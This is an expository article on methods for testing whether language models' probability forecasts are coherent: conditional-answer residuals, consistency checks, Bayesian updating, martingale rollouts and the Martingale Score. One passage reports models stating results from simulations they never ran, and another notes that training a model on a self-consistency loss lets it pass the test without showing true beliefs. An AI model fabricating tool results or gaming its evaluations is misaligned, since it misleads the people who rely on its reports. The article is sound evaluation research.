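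The updated residual needs the same treatment, with the same wordings before and after the report. Potash used each wording only once, so the noise estimate presumably also includes random variation in the model's answers to the same prompt.

### Conditional answers from seven models

Potash gave seven language models short sets of records and asked about a fact that the records leave uncertain. In one item, three sources have reported on whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees some of the sources' past records. It must give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless. In the correct answers, the last two probabilities, weighted by how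 likely the newspaper is to be careful or careless, average to the overall probability of closure (0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307).

Other items ask which fault a machine has, pose causal questions, or use factual claims split into parts that sources confirm or deny. Potash kept only items where the answer to the main question differs by at least 10 to 15 points depending on the answer to the hidden one. Without such a filter, a model could pass by ignoring the supposition.

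All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives their results in log-odds. An asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
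| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 |

The direct answer differs from the weighted average by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first averages the sizes of the residuals and the second squares them, which gives large residuals more weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro's second figure is higher than its first because it is almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

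Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual and almost the same noise, but after the noise correction, only Gemini has a persistent residual clearly above zero. Averaging over several wordings should therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. For most of the models, the persistent residual is nearly all variation rather than a constant offset, so no fixed correction would remove it.

The models did well when the records stated every number, as in the textile item. On the invented items of this kind, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. These items test arithmetic as much as judgment. Residuals were much larger when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester interested in a predictor's judgment should therefore include questions that calculation alone can't answer.

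Potash also compared the answers with the correct probability for every item and found that inconsistent answers were less accurate for every model. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with residuals below 0.1, although the two most coherent models had only a handful of residuals above 0.5.

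Part of this link is unavoidable, because if two estimates of one quantity differ by 0.5, at least one must be at least 0.25 from the truth. Which estimate was worse depended on the model. When the residual was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all items, no model's weighted average beat its direct answer more than half the time, so replacing the direct answer with the average would not be a reliable fix.

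A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times its mean residual. Some of that error comes from how the model turns words like "usually" into numbers. It can do this consistently and still get different numbers from the ones behind the item.

All of these results come from conditional answers, where the prompt asks the model to suppose that it learns something "from a completely reliable check". Potash never put the same information into the records as fact and asked again, so the study measures the first residual in the bridge example but not the second.

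### An earlier check and an attempted repair

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already used the conditional-answer check on real forecasting questions. They call it ExpEvidence, for expected evidence, and it is one of their ten rules. They pair a claim with a second question and ask for the claim's probability given each possible answer to that question. In one example, they ask whether the space industry's yearly revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, then ask again supposing that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026, and again supposing that they don't.

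This supposition probably has little bearing on the claim, which weakens the test. A forecaster that ignores the supposition and repeats its first answer passes. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything also passes. They chose pairs that a language model had scored as relevant to each other, but they didn't require the supposition to change the answer.

To compare violations of different rules, they measure how much a trader could be sure of winning. If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat a winning bet without limit, so the profit wouldn't measure the size of the violation. They therefore imagine a market that raises its price as the trader buys, which limits the profit. They count a set of answers as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01 when the market's stake is one dollar. Giving a claim 50% and its negation 60% is just enough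 to meet this threshold.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the expected-evidence check on 47% of question sets from prediction markets and 45% of those made from news articles. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They can't be compared directly with Potash's residuals because the questions and measures differ.

The check was also a poor guide to which forecasters were accurate. Paleka and colleagues correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, the mean squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes. The correlation was 0.20 on the market questions and −0.11 on the news questions. Violations of a related rule, that the probability of two claims both being true equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, correlated much more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 and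 0.71. Potash's link between residual and error doesn't contradict this, because it compares answers from a single model rather than different models.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to repair inconsistent forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model a question and some related questions, finds the consistent set of probabilities that a trader would bet on against the model's answers, and returns the adjusted answer to the first question. They applied it to GPT-4o mini for four rounds, using the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. The average violation of that rule fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but violations of the rule about two claims together rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

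Repairs using the expected-evidence rule went better. After four rounds, the average violation of that rule had fallen from 0.015 to 0.007, the averages for the other nine rules had also fallen, and the Brier score had improved to 0.173. But the share of question sets that failed the negation rule rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues concluded that making forecasts consistent on one rule does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. A predictor trained to pass one version of a test might therefore fail others, so a tester should keep some versions out of training.

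### Evidence in the context

Paleka and colleagues did not test updating separately. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* by stating evidence as fact in the text. They studied base models, which have only learned to continue text, and read the probabilities from their next-word predictions.

In one example, a speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each name before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured the probability it assigned to that evidence after text naming Austen as the favourite, and after text naming Shakespeare. By Bayes's rule, if the evidence is four times as probable with Austen as with Shakespeare, it should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by four.

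A tester who compares two possibilities at a time doesn't need a complete list of authors or of things the speaker might have said. This method also tests individual updates rather than the average over all possible reports.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual changes in a model's log-odds and the changes implied by the probabilities it assigned to the evidence. Among the smallest and largest models in five families, it ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters, and it generally rose with model size. A correlation ignores the overall size of the changes, so a model whose log-odds always changed by half the implied amount would still score 1.

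Imran and colleagues therefore also fitted a slope, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for those same ten. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the slope was 0.46, so evidence that should have quadrupled the odds would not quite have doubled them. They don't know why the models updated too little, but suspect it has to do with how improbable the evidence phrases were compared with the names.

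As with the exaggerator, a fault like this may barely show in an average over reports. If the well predictor moved only half as far in log-odds as it should, it would go from 30% to either 55% or 17%, and the weighted average would still be about 29%.

Other models seem to err in the opposite direction. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, presented published biological results to models one at a time and asked after each how likely a hypothesis was. They compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model updated too much, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least accurate, an untrained Qwen3 that answered without reasoning first, made updates about eight times larger in log-odds than the outcomes justified.

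The two findings can both be right because they use different standards. Imran and colleagues test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other by comparing its update with its own probabilities for the evidence. Igoe and colleagues instead compare the update with the facts. A model that greatly overrates some evidence could update less than its own probabilities imply but more than the evidence warrants.

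Filbry and colleagues applied that internal standard to newer models. A model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and gave a probability for each candidate as the answers came in. The researchers also asked it how likely each answer would be for each animal, then used Bayes's rule to calculate what its probabilities should have become. Models that answered without reasoning drifted far from the calculated values after a few questions. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The list of candidate animals changed during the game, so the comparison doesn't test updating alone.

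In a second task, they gave the models all the probabilities needed to classify invented proteins. Reasoning models got almost exactly the right answer when a formula could give it. When the calculation needed a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly until it could run code. Without that tool, the models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. A tester who supplies complicated numerical evidence may therefore be measuring whether the predictor has a tool for doing the calculation.

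None of these studies presents the same report first as a supposition and then as a fact, so none measures the difference that came to 7.4 points in the bridge example. Measuring it would take only a few more calls per item.

### Asking the predictor to forecast its own answer

In a more direct variant, the tester describes in advance the prompt that will follow each report and asks what probability the predictor will give in reply. If the predictor expects to update properly, the average of these forecasts, weighted by the probability of each report, should equal its current answer. Potash, Paleka et al., Imran et al., Filbry et al. and Igoe et al. don't include this kind of question.

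The forecasts can be wrong, so the tester still needs the real updated answers. Suppose the bridge predictor forecasts that it will answer 70%, 20% and 45%, as it does on the suppositions. The expected average is 50%, but its real answers average 57.4%. The predictor has then mispredicted its response to evidence, and the tester couldn't detect this from the forecasts alone.

Suppose instead that the predictor correctly forecasts 76%, 34% and 46%. It then expects to overshoot what it currently thinks the reports warrant. The tester can check whether it allows for this by asking the reflection question, "Suppose that you will answer 76% tomorrow. How likely is it that the bridge will reopen?" Only the "no cracks" report leads to 76%, so the predictor should repeat the 70% it gave conditional on that report. The six-point difference between 76% and 70% is the correction D in Briggs's Distorted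 Reflection.

The word "you" is ambiguous in these questions. A language model may take it to mean a typical forecaster, or the assistant character it has learned to play, and predict a sensible answer instead of its own. The question is less ambiguous if it includes the exact text of the later prompt and names the model that will answer it and the settings used.

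## Testing with data the model generates itself

A tester who writes the evidence has to invent some of the reports, and a model that detects this may give them less weight. Alternatively, the model can generate the evidence. The model predicts the next observation, the tester samples one from that prediction and adds it to the context as if it were real, and the model predicts again. Repeating this produces a rollout, a sequence of observations that come only from the model's own forecasts. A rollout contains no new information about the world, so the model's forecast, averaged over many rollouts, should equal its initial forecast.

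Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It has a language model fill in the other 50, repeats this many times, and uses the average result to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecast of recovery tends to rise with each patient it generates, the generated data will make the drug look better. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same problem for researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents.

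Sampling also weights each observation by the model's own probability for it. An observation that the model gives a 60% chance appears in about 60% of the rollouts, so the tester can take a plain average over rollouts without knowing how often the observation occurs in the world.

### Exchangeable sequences and the coin rule

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. For coin tosses, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as tails-heads-heads. In symbols, for every reordering s of the numbers 1 to n:

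```
P(Z1 = z1, ..., Zn = zn) = P(Z1 = zs(1), ..., Zn = zs(n))
```

A sequence is conditionally identically distributed if, given everything seen so far, each future observation has the same distribution as the next one:

```
P(Z(n+k) = z | Z1, ..., Zn) = P(Z(n+1) = z | Z1, ..., Zn)   for every n and k
```

This second condition is the martingale property for forecasts of the next observation. The left side is the average forecast the model will give after k − 1 more observations, and the right side is its forecast now.

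A Bayesian who starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely satisfies both conditions. After k heads in n tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is (k+1)/(n+2). After two heads in three tosses, that is 3/5, or 60%. Another heads would raise it to 4/6 and a tails would lower it to 3/6, and the average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The same holds for any k and n:

```
p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)
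average next forecast = p × (k + 2)/(n + 3) + (1 − p) × (k + 1)/(n + 3)
                      = (k + 1 + p)/(n + 3)
                      = p × (n + 3)/(n + 3) = p
```

The last line uses k + 1 = p × (n + 2). The order of the tosses makes no difference either, since the rule gives heads-heads-tails 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 and tails-heads-heads 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. If a model moved to 70% after the extra heads, instead of 66.7%, its next forecast would average 62%, a drift of two points after a single made-up toss.

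Every exchangeable sequence is conditionally identically distributed, but not every conditionally identically distributed sequence is exchangeable. Suppose a predictor's forecast of heads stays at 50% after the first toss, moves to 2/3 if the second toss is heads or 1/3 if it is tails, and never changes again. Its average forecast stays at 50%, so it passes a rollout test. But it gives heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/12 and tails-heads-heads a probability of 1/6, and exchangeability requires these to be equal. To catch this, a tester has to shuffle the observed data and compare the forecasts.

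The link with Bayesian reasoning comes from a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. An exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if someone had picked a coin at random from a collection with different biases and then kept tossing it. Forecasts for such a sequence are therefore those of a Bayesian with some prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the theorem covers a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only if the sequences it generates are exchangeable.

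A rational predictor must satisfy this form of the equality only when the order of the observations carries no information. In March, the forecast temperature for a day three weeks away should be higher than the forecast for tomorrow, so a weather model whose rollouts warm up is not at fault. For a fixed event such as the tenth toss, a model can't fail the test if the tester calculates its forecast by averaging over rollouts of the first nine, because that average is the forecast. The fault that rollouts can reveal is a difference between the model's forecasts for the next toss and the tenth toss when it has been told that both are tosses of the same coin.

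### The martingale posterior

By a theorem of Doob's, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges. So if a model has the martingale property, its forecast in each rollout eventually settles on a value, which differs from rollout to rollout. Starting from two heads in three tosses, the coin rule's forecast might settle near 45% in one rollout and near 80% in another.

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, named the distribution of these limits the martingale posterior. For the coin rule, it is the ordinary Bayesian distribution over the coin's bias, which here has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Fong and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a quantity like the bias is uncertainty about missing observations, since anyone who had seen all the tosses would know it. In one demonstration, they took ten draws from a bell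 curve with an unknown mean, then repeatedly used a Bayesian's forecasts to generate a thousand more. The spread of the final estimates closely matched the textbook posterior.

The same procedure works for a forecasting rule with no stated prior, provided that its forecasts converge and the limits average to its initial forecast. It appeals to people who study language models because those models have no stated prior.

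It also shows how much of the predictor's uncertainty more data could remove, which a single forecast can't show. After 599 heads in 998 tosses, the coin rule again gives 60%, but most of its rollouts would settle within a point or two of 60%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the next toss itself, whereas in the earlier case more tosses would greatly reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the coin.

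A rule can have a well-defined martingale posterior and still make unreasonable forecasts. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of k/n, the share of heads so far. After two heads in three tosses, its average next forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3, which equals its current forecast, so it passes the martingale test. But after three heads in three tosses, it gives heads a probability of 1, and its forecast stays there because every rollout contains only heads.

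### Running the test

1. Give the model some observed data, and tell it that the observations are independent draws from one source.

2. Generate many rollouts from this starting point. Write the generated observations in the same format as the real ones, so that the model can't tell them apart.

3. At each step, average the model's forecasts over all the rollouts. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, average the generated observations instead.

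4. Calculate statistics that should be zero, on average, if the martingale property holds.

5. Put a reference Bayesian, such as the coin rule, through the same procedure hundreds of times. The range that contains 95% of its results is the confidence band for the model's statistics.

Falck and colleagues use two main statistics, averaged over all positions and rollouts:

```
T1 = (observations in the first half of the rollout) − (observations in the second half)
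T2 = (next observation − observation k steps ahead) × (current observation)
```

T1 measures drift. T2 detects forecasts that depend too much on the latest observation, even if the average forecast is stable. Suppose a model gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads, then gives each later toss an 80% chance of matching the one before it. The average forecast stays at 50%, so T1 is about zero. But after heads, the chance of heads is 80% on the next toss and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on the one after that. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, with k = 2, T2 is about 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.68) = 0.06.

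The band narrows as the model generates more data. With 200 rollouts of a fair coin, chance should move T1 no more than about 2.8 percentage points from zero if each rollout has 25 tosses, and about 1.4 points if each has 100. A model with the same two-point drift could therefore pass on short rollouts and fail on long ones.

No language model is an exact Bayesian, so Falck and colleagues also set a tolerance for small errors of 0.1/n, or 0.002 after 50 observed tosses. They scale it by 1/n because a Bayesian's variance for the coin's bias shrinks in that proportion, and an error much smaller than that variance hardly affects what the forecasts imply about the model's uncertainty.

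### Early results on coins, numbers and patients

The 2024 study tested GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

In the first task, the models saw 20, 50 or 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. When the rollouts were half as long as the observed data, most results fell inside the bands. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3, which was too weak for the task. When the rollouts were twice as long as the data, more models fell outside them. Falck and colleagues also ran Llama 2 and Mistral for ten times the length of the data, and both models' forecasts kept climbing toward 1, the symbol for heads.

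Narrower bands explain part of this, but they can hardly explain an increase that continues for a thousand tosses. Falck and colleagues point out that small failures accumulate, so they based their main conclusions on fairly short rollouts. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100.

The second task used numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. When the mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, even on short rollouts. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers with a variance of 0.71, although a Bayesian who knows that the draws have a variance of 1 but doesn't know the mean must predict a variance above 1. In the third task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read records of patients with and without fever, then generated diagnoses of an invented disease for further patients.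 Both deviated from the reference Bayesian.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall, and they were the only models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made the problem worse, but they tested too few models to show whether it did. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on data like the test data, which helped, but the model still didn't pass every check.

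In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exact Bayesians, but argue that these failures make ordinary forecasts only slightly worse. They compared the models' forecasts with a Bayesian's using log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. After 256 coin tosses, the models' extra loss was 0.020 bits per toss for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version.

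Even numbers this small can reflect moderate errors, because log loss penalizes such errors lightly. Answering 58% when the right answer is 50% adds only about 0.02 bits. Chlon and colleagues also scored single forecasts from supplied data, so their result is compatible with the drift that Falck and colleagues found. An error too small to matter in one forecast can build up when the model repeatedly conditions on its own output.

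Chlon and colleagues found one source of the order-sensitivity. They trained small transformers on coin tosses, with and without the signals that normally give a transformer each item's position in a sequence. Reordering the tosses changed the forecasts when the transformers had any of four standard kinds of signal, but had no measurable effect when they had none. So at least some of the failures come from how the network processes text, which is much less worrying than a hidden aim.

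Statisticians disagree about whether a model that fails a martingale test is still usable. *TabMGP* (2025) finds that TabPFN, a transformer for predicting from tables of data, satisfies neither the martingale property nor a weaker version of it. For that reason, other researchers had used TabPFN's forecasts only for the first step of the rollout, but *TabMGP* uses them throughout.

### Repeated answers to one question

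*From Drift to Coherence*, by SongEun Kim and colleagues, applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what people normally ask language models than coins and bell curves are. The prompt tells the model to write a list of 100 answers to the same question, each sampled from the model's own probabilities for the options. After each answer, the researchers read the exact probability the model gives each option for the next one. Because every answer concerns the same question, no trend in the world could justify a change in the average probabilities.

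On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted sharply over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B and on two other question sets, AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave the same result.

Two methods each reduced the drift substantially, and combining them reduced it the most. The first was to ask the question in the normal way a few times, in separate calls, and paste the replies at the start of the list as seed answers. The second was to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss, which penalizes differences between its average forecast at an early step and its average forecast at a later one. The later forecast is held fixed, so training moves the early forecasts toward it.

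The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's preferred option was correct, in per cent. "Settled" means the average share of each option over long lists of answers. For the fine-tuned model, the researchers used the first forecast because it drifted little afterward.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Settled, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
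| Settled, one seed | 59.2 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
| Settled, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The effect on calibration was mixed. Compared with asking directly, using five seeds without fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU but increased it from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Fine-tuning with five seeds reduced the CommonsenseQA gap to 0.07.

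### Does settling down vindicate the model?

Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to burn-in, the opening stretch that statisticians discard from a simulation. They think the model has a coherent belief but doesn't reach it straight away. If so, the early violations would matter little, and a tester could ignore the first few answers.

For the lists without seeds, the accuracy figures count against treating the settled answers as the model's true beliefs. Llama's settled answers were 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than its direct answers, and OLMo 3 7B's were 8 to 18 points less accurate. If the settled answers were true beliefs, each model's direct answers would be more accurate than its beliefs. It seems more likely that the unusual prompt, or the growing list of answers, made the forecasts worse.

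Seed answers close the gap because they put the direct answers into the context. Kim and colleagues argue from the law of total expectation that seeding leaves the average settled belief unchanged. This can't be right for Llama on CommonsenseQA, where the option favoured by that average was correct 50% of the time without seeds and 78% with five. The law would apply if the seeds came from the list-writing prompt, but they came from the ordinary question, which the model answers differently.

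A stable list might also reflect copying. A model that repeated each option in proportion to its share of the list so far would satisfy the martingale property whatever the question, as the k/n rule does for coins. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list steadies the model by giving it information about its own uncertainty, but copying would produce much the same outputs and would be little evidence of what the model believes.

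An average that levels off doesn't guarantee the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The model that tended to repeat its last toss violated the property even though its average was perfectly stable. Kim and colleagues' main measure of drift is stricter than the overall average because it starts from particular lists of up to eight earlier answers, but they checked only a few of the possible lists.

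The early drift may be a failure to follow instructions rather than a change of opinion. The prompt tells the model to sample each answer independently and ignore its earlier answers, so a model that obeyed would give the same probabilities at every step. Failing to follow this instruction is a different fault from updating badly.

People who rely on a predictor usually see only its first answer, so that answer matters most. They act on it even if the forecast would have settled somewhere else after five more answers. The self-consistency loss does address the first answer, but it trains the model to pass this very test, so a pass becomes much weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

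A tester can separate some of these explanations by recording the direct answer, the first forecast in the list and the settled forecast. Any difference between the first and settled forecasts is drift. The change of prompt accounts for any difference between the direct answer and the first forecast, and if that difference is large, the rollouts test a forecast the model wouldn't give in normal use.

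## Testing whether further reasoning shifts beliefs predictably

A language model can also change its answer by reasoning for longer, without receiving any new observations, real or generated. For example, it might give a 30% probability that a company will go bankrupt this year if it has to answer immediately, but 45% after writing out a page of considerations. A tester can check whether such changes have a predictable direction, but it isn't obvious that a rational predictor must avoid predictable changes of this kind.

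### Does the equality apply to thinking?

The usual derivation doesn't cover further reasoning, because it assumes static coherence, and a statically coherent predictor has nothing left to work out. For example, it would immediately give 0% to the claim that 10,403 is prime, because 10,403 = 101 × 103. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about the digits of pi. A perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of any true claim about them as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

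A real predictor has to start without knowing whether 10,403 is prime. About 27% of numbers of this size that end in 3 are prime, so that is a sensible first credence. The predictor might then check whether 3 divides the number. A third of such numbers are divisible by 3, and if this one is, the credence should fall to zero. Otherwise it should rise to 40.5%. The average is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 0.405 = 0.27, so the equality holds if the predictor treats the result of a calculation like a report. But the probability axioms can't require this, since they don't allow uncertainty about whether 3 divides 10,403.

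### The answer from logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a standard for this kind of uncertainty. They imagine a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises those probabilities every day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The probabilities again serve as prices for $1 tickets. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast lets a trader make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only limited losses. They describe an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use.

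Suppose that tickets priced above 60 cents reliably gained ten cents after another day's thought. A trader could buy one each day, sell it the next day, and repeat this forever. A logical inductor's prices can't allow that, so the pattern must eventually disappear. The formal result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call No Expected Net Update, is:

```
P_n(A_n) ≈ E_n[ P_f(n)(A_n) ]
```

Here A_n is the nth claim on a list that a computer can write out quickly, P_n(A_n) is the inductor's credence in it on day n, and f(n) is some later day. The right side is the inductor's day-n expectation of its credence in A_n on day f(n). The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, stresses that the inductor's later credences can draw on longer reasoning as well as newly proved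 theorems.

A second theorem resembles the reflection principle. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above 95%, its present credence under that supposition is at least about 95%, even if it currently thinks the claim unlikely. The theorem makes an exception that the reflection principle lacks, illustrated by the sentence "My later credence in this sentence will be below 50%". If the later credence is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the inductor would be wrong to adopt that credence now. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one. The inductor gives the sentence a very low probability if it supposes that the later credence will be exactly 50%, but roughly 50% if it supposes only that the later credence will be extremely close to 50%.

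These theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day, because they set no limit on how large n must be before the gap becomes small. A logical inductor whose credences were all set to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every provable claim, the time the inductor will take to become nearly certain of it.

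Drift in a language model's answers on a few hundred questions therefore doesn't violate any theorem. It is still worth testing for, because if a tester can predict the change from the first answer alone, using a straight-line formula, the model could have made the same correction before answering. That correction takes almost no computation, so lack of time hardly excuses leaving it out, though it may excuse a failure to factorise a large number.

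### How the Martingale Score works

*Martingale Score*, by Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu, Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap, looks for such a formula. The line that it fits has this form, where the two beliefs come before and after some reasoning:

```
change = later belief − starting belief
change = a + M × starting belief + error
```

The score is the slope M, which should be zero under the martingale property. A positive M means that higher starting beliefs tend to move up more, or down less, than lower ones. The study calls this belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of an existing view regardless of the evidence.

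For example, if beliefs of 30%, 50% and 70% become 28%, 50% and 72%, the slope is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The published scores apply to each reasoning step, so the effect of a small slope can compound. With a slope of 0.1 at every step, a belief of 70% would reach about 82% after five steps.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. The models had no system prompt, one with instructions to argue only for their existing belief, or one with instructions to consider that they might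 be wrong.

A judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and filled in a probability for each step. The study used these probabilities rather than ones the models stated, because stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

### Mostly positive slopes

There were 54 chain-of-thought setups, each combining a model, a domain and a prompt. The slope was positive in 51 of them, and in 48 it was also significantly different from zero. The table gives the published averages for chain of thought. For debate, it gives averages calculated from the published slopes.

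| Domain | Chain of thought, mean | Positive slopes | Debate, mean | Positive slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

The 0.086 figure for paper review matches the average absolute value of the slopes, while the signed average is 0.057. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but on paper reviews the average slope was much higher with debate than without it.

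The three negative chain-of-thought slopes all came from paper reviews under the prompt that told models to stick to their existing belief. One of them, −0.149 for DeepSeek V3, was larger in magnitude than any positive chain-of-thought slope. These results raise some doubt about the slope as a measure of entrenchment, because that prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment. Across all setups, the average score was 0.082 with this prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the prompt for critical thinking. The confidence intervals overlap heavily.

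Steeper slopes went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues compared the size of each setup's slope with its Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. In the chain-of-thought forecasting setups, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. They didn't demonstrate the same link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth.

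All six models date from 2024 or 2025. DeepSeek R1, the only one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. He and colleagues say they didn't study such models systematically, so their averages may not describe current systems, which commonly have that training.

The closest follow-ups with newer models change the task by adding new evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, applied a corrected version of the score to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found negative slopes, the opposite of entrenchment, but their models received fresh experimental data between readings. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations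 of model and reasoning task. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Reasoning also improved how all three models in Filbry and colleagues' animal-guessing game updated their beliefs. These results make it risky to assume that more reasoning entrenches current models, though none of them isolates the effect of reasoning without new evidence.

### Entrenchment or a cautious first answer

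A positive slope shows a mismatch between starting and later beliefs, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose a model's first answers are too close to 50%. It gives 68% when its information warrants 70%, and 32% when its information warrants 30%, and reasoning then corrects both. The changes are +2 and −2 points, so the slope is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, slightly above the ChangeMyView average. This slope comes from reasoning fixing the first answers, so it would be wrong to call it entrenchment.

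Comparing the answers with outcomes can distinguish the two explanations. If the later answers are better calibrated than the first ones, the first ones were underconfident. If claims given a final probability of 80% come true only 70% of the time, the reasoning may have added unjustified confidence.

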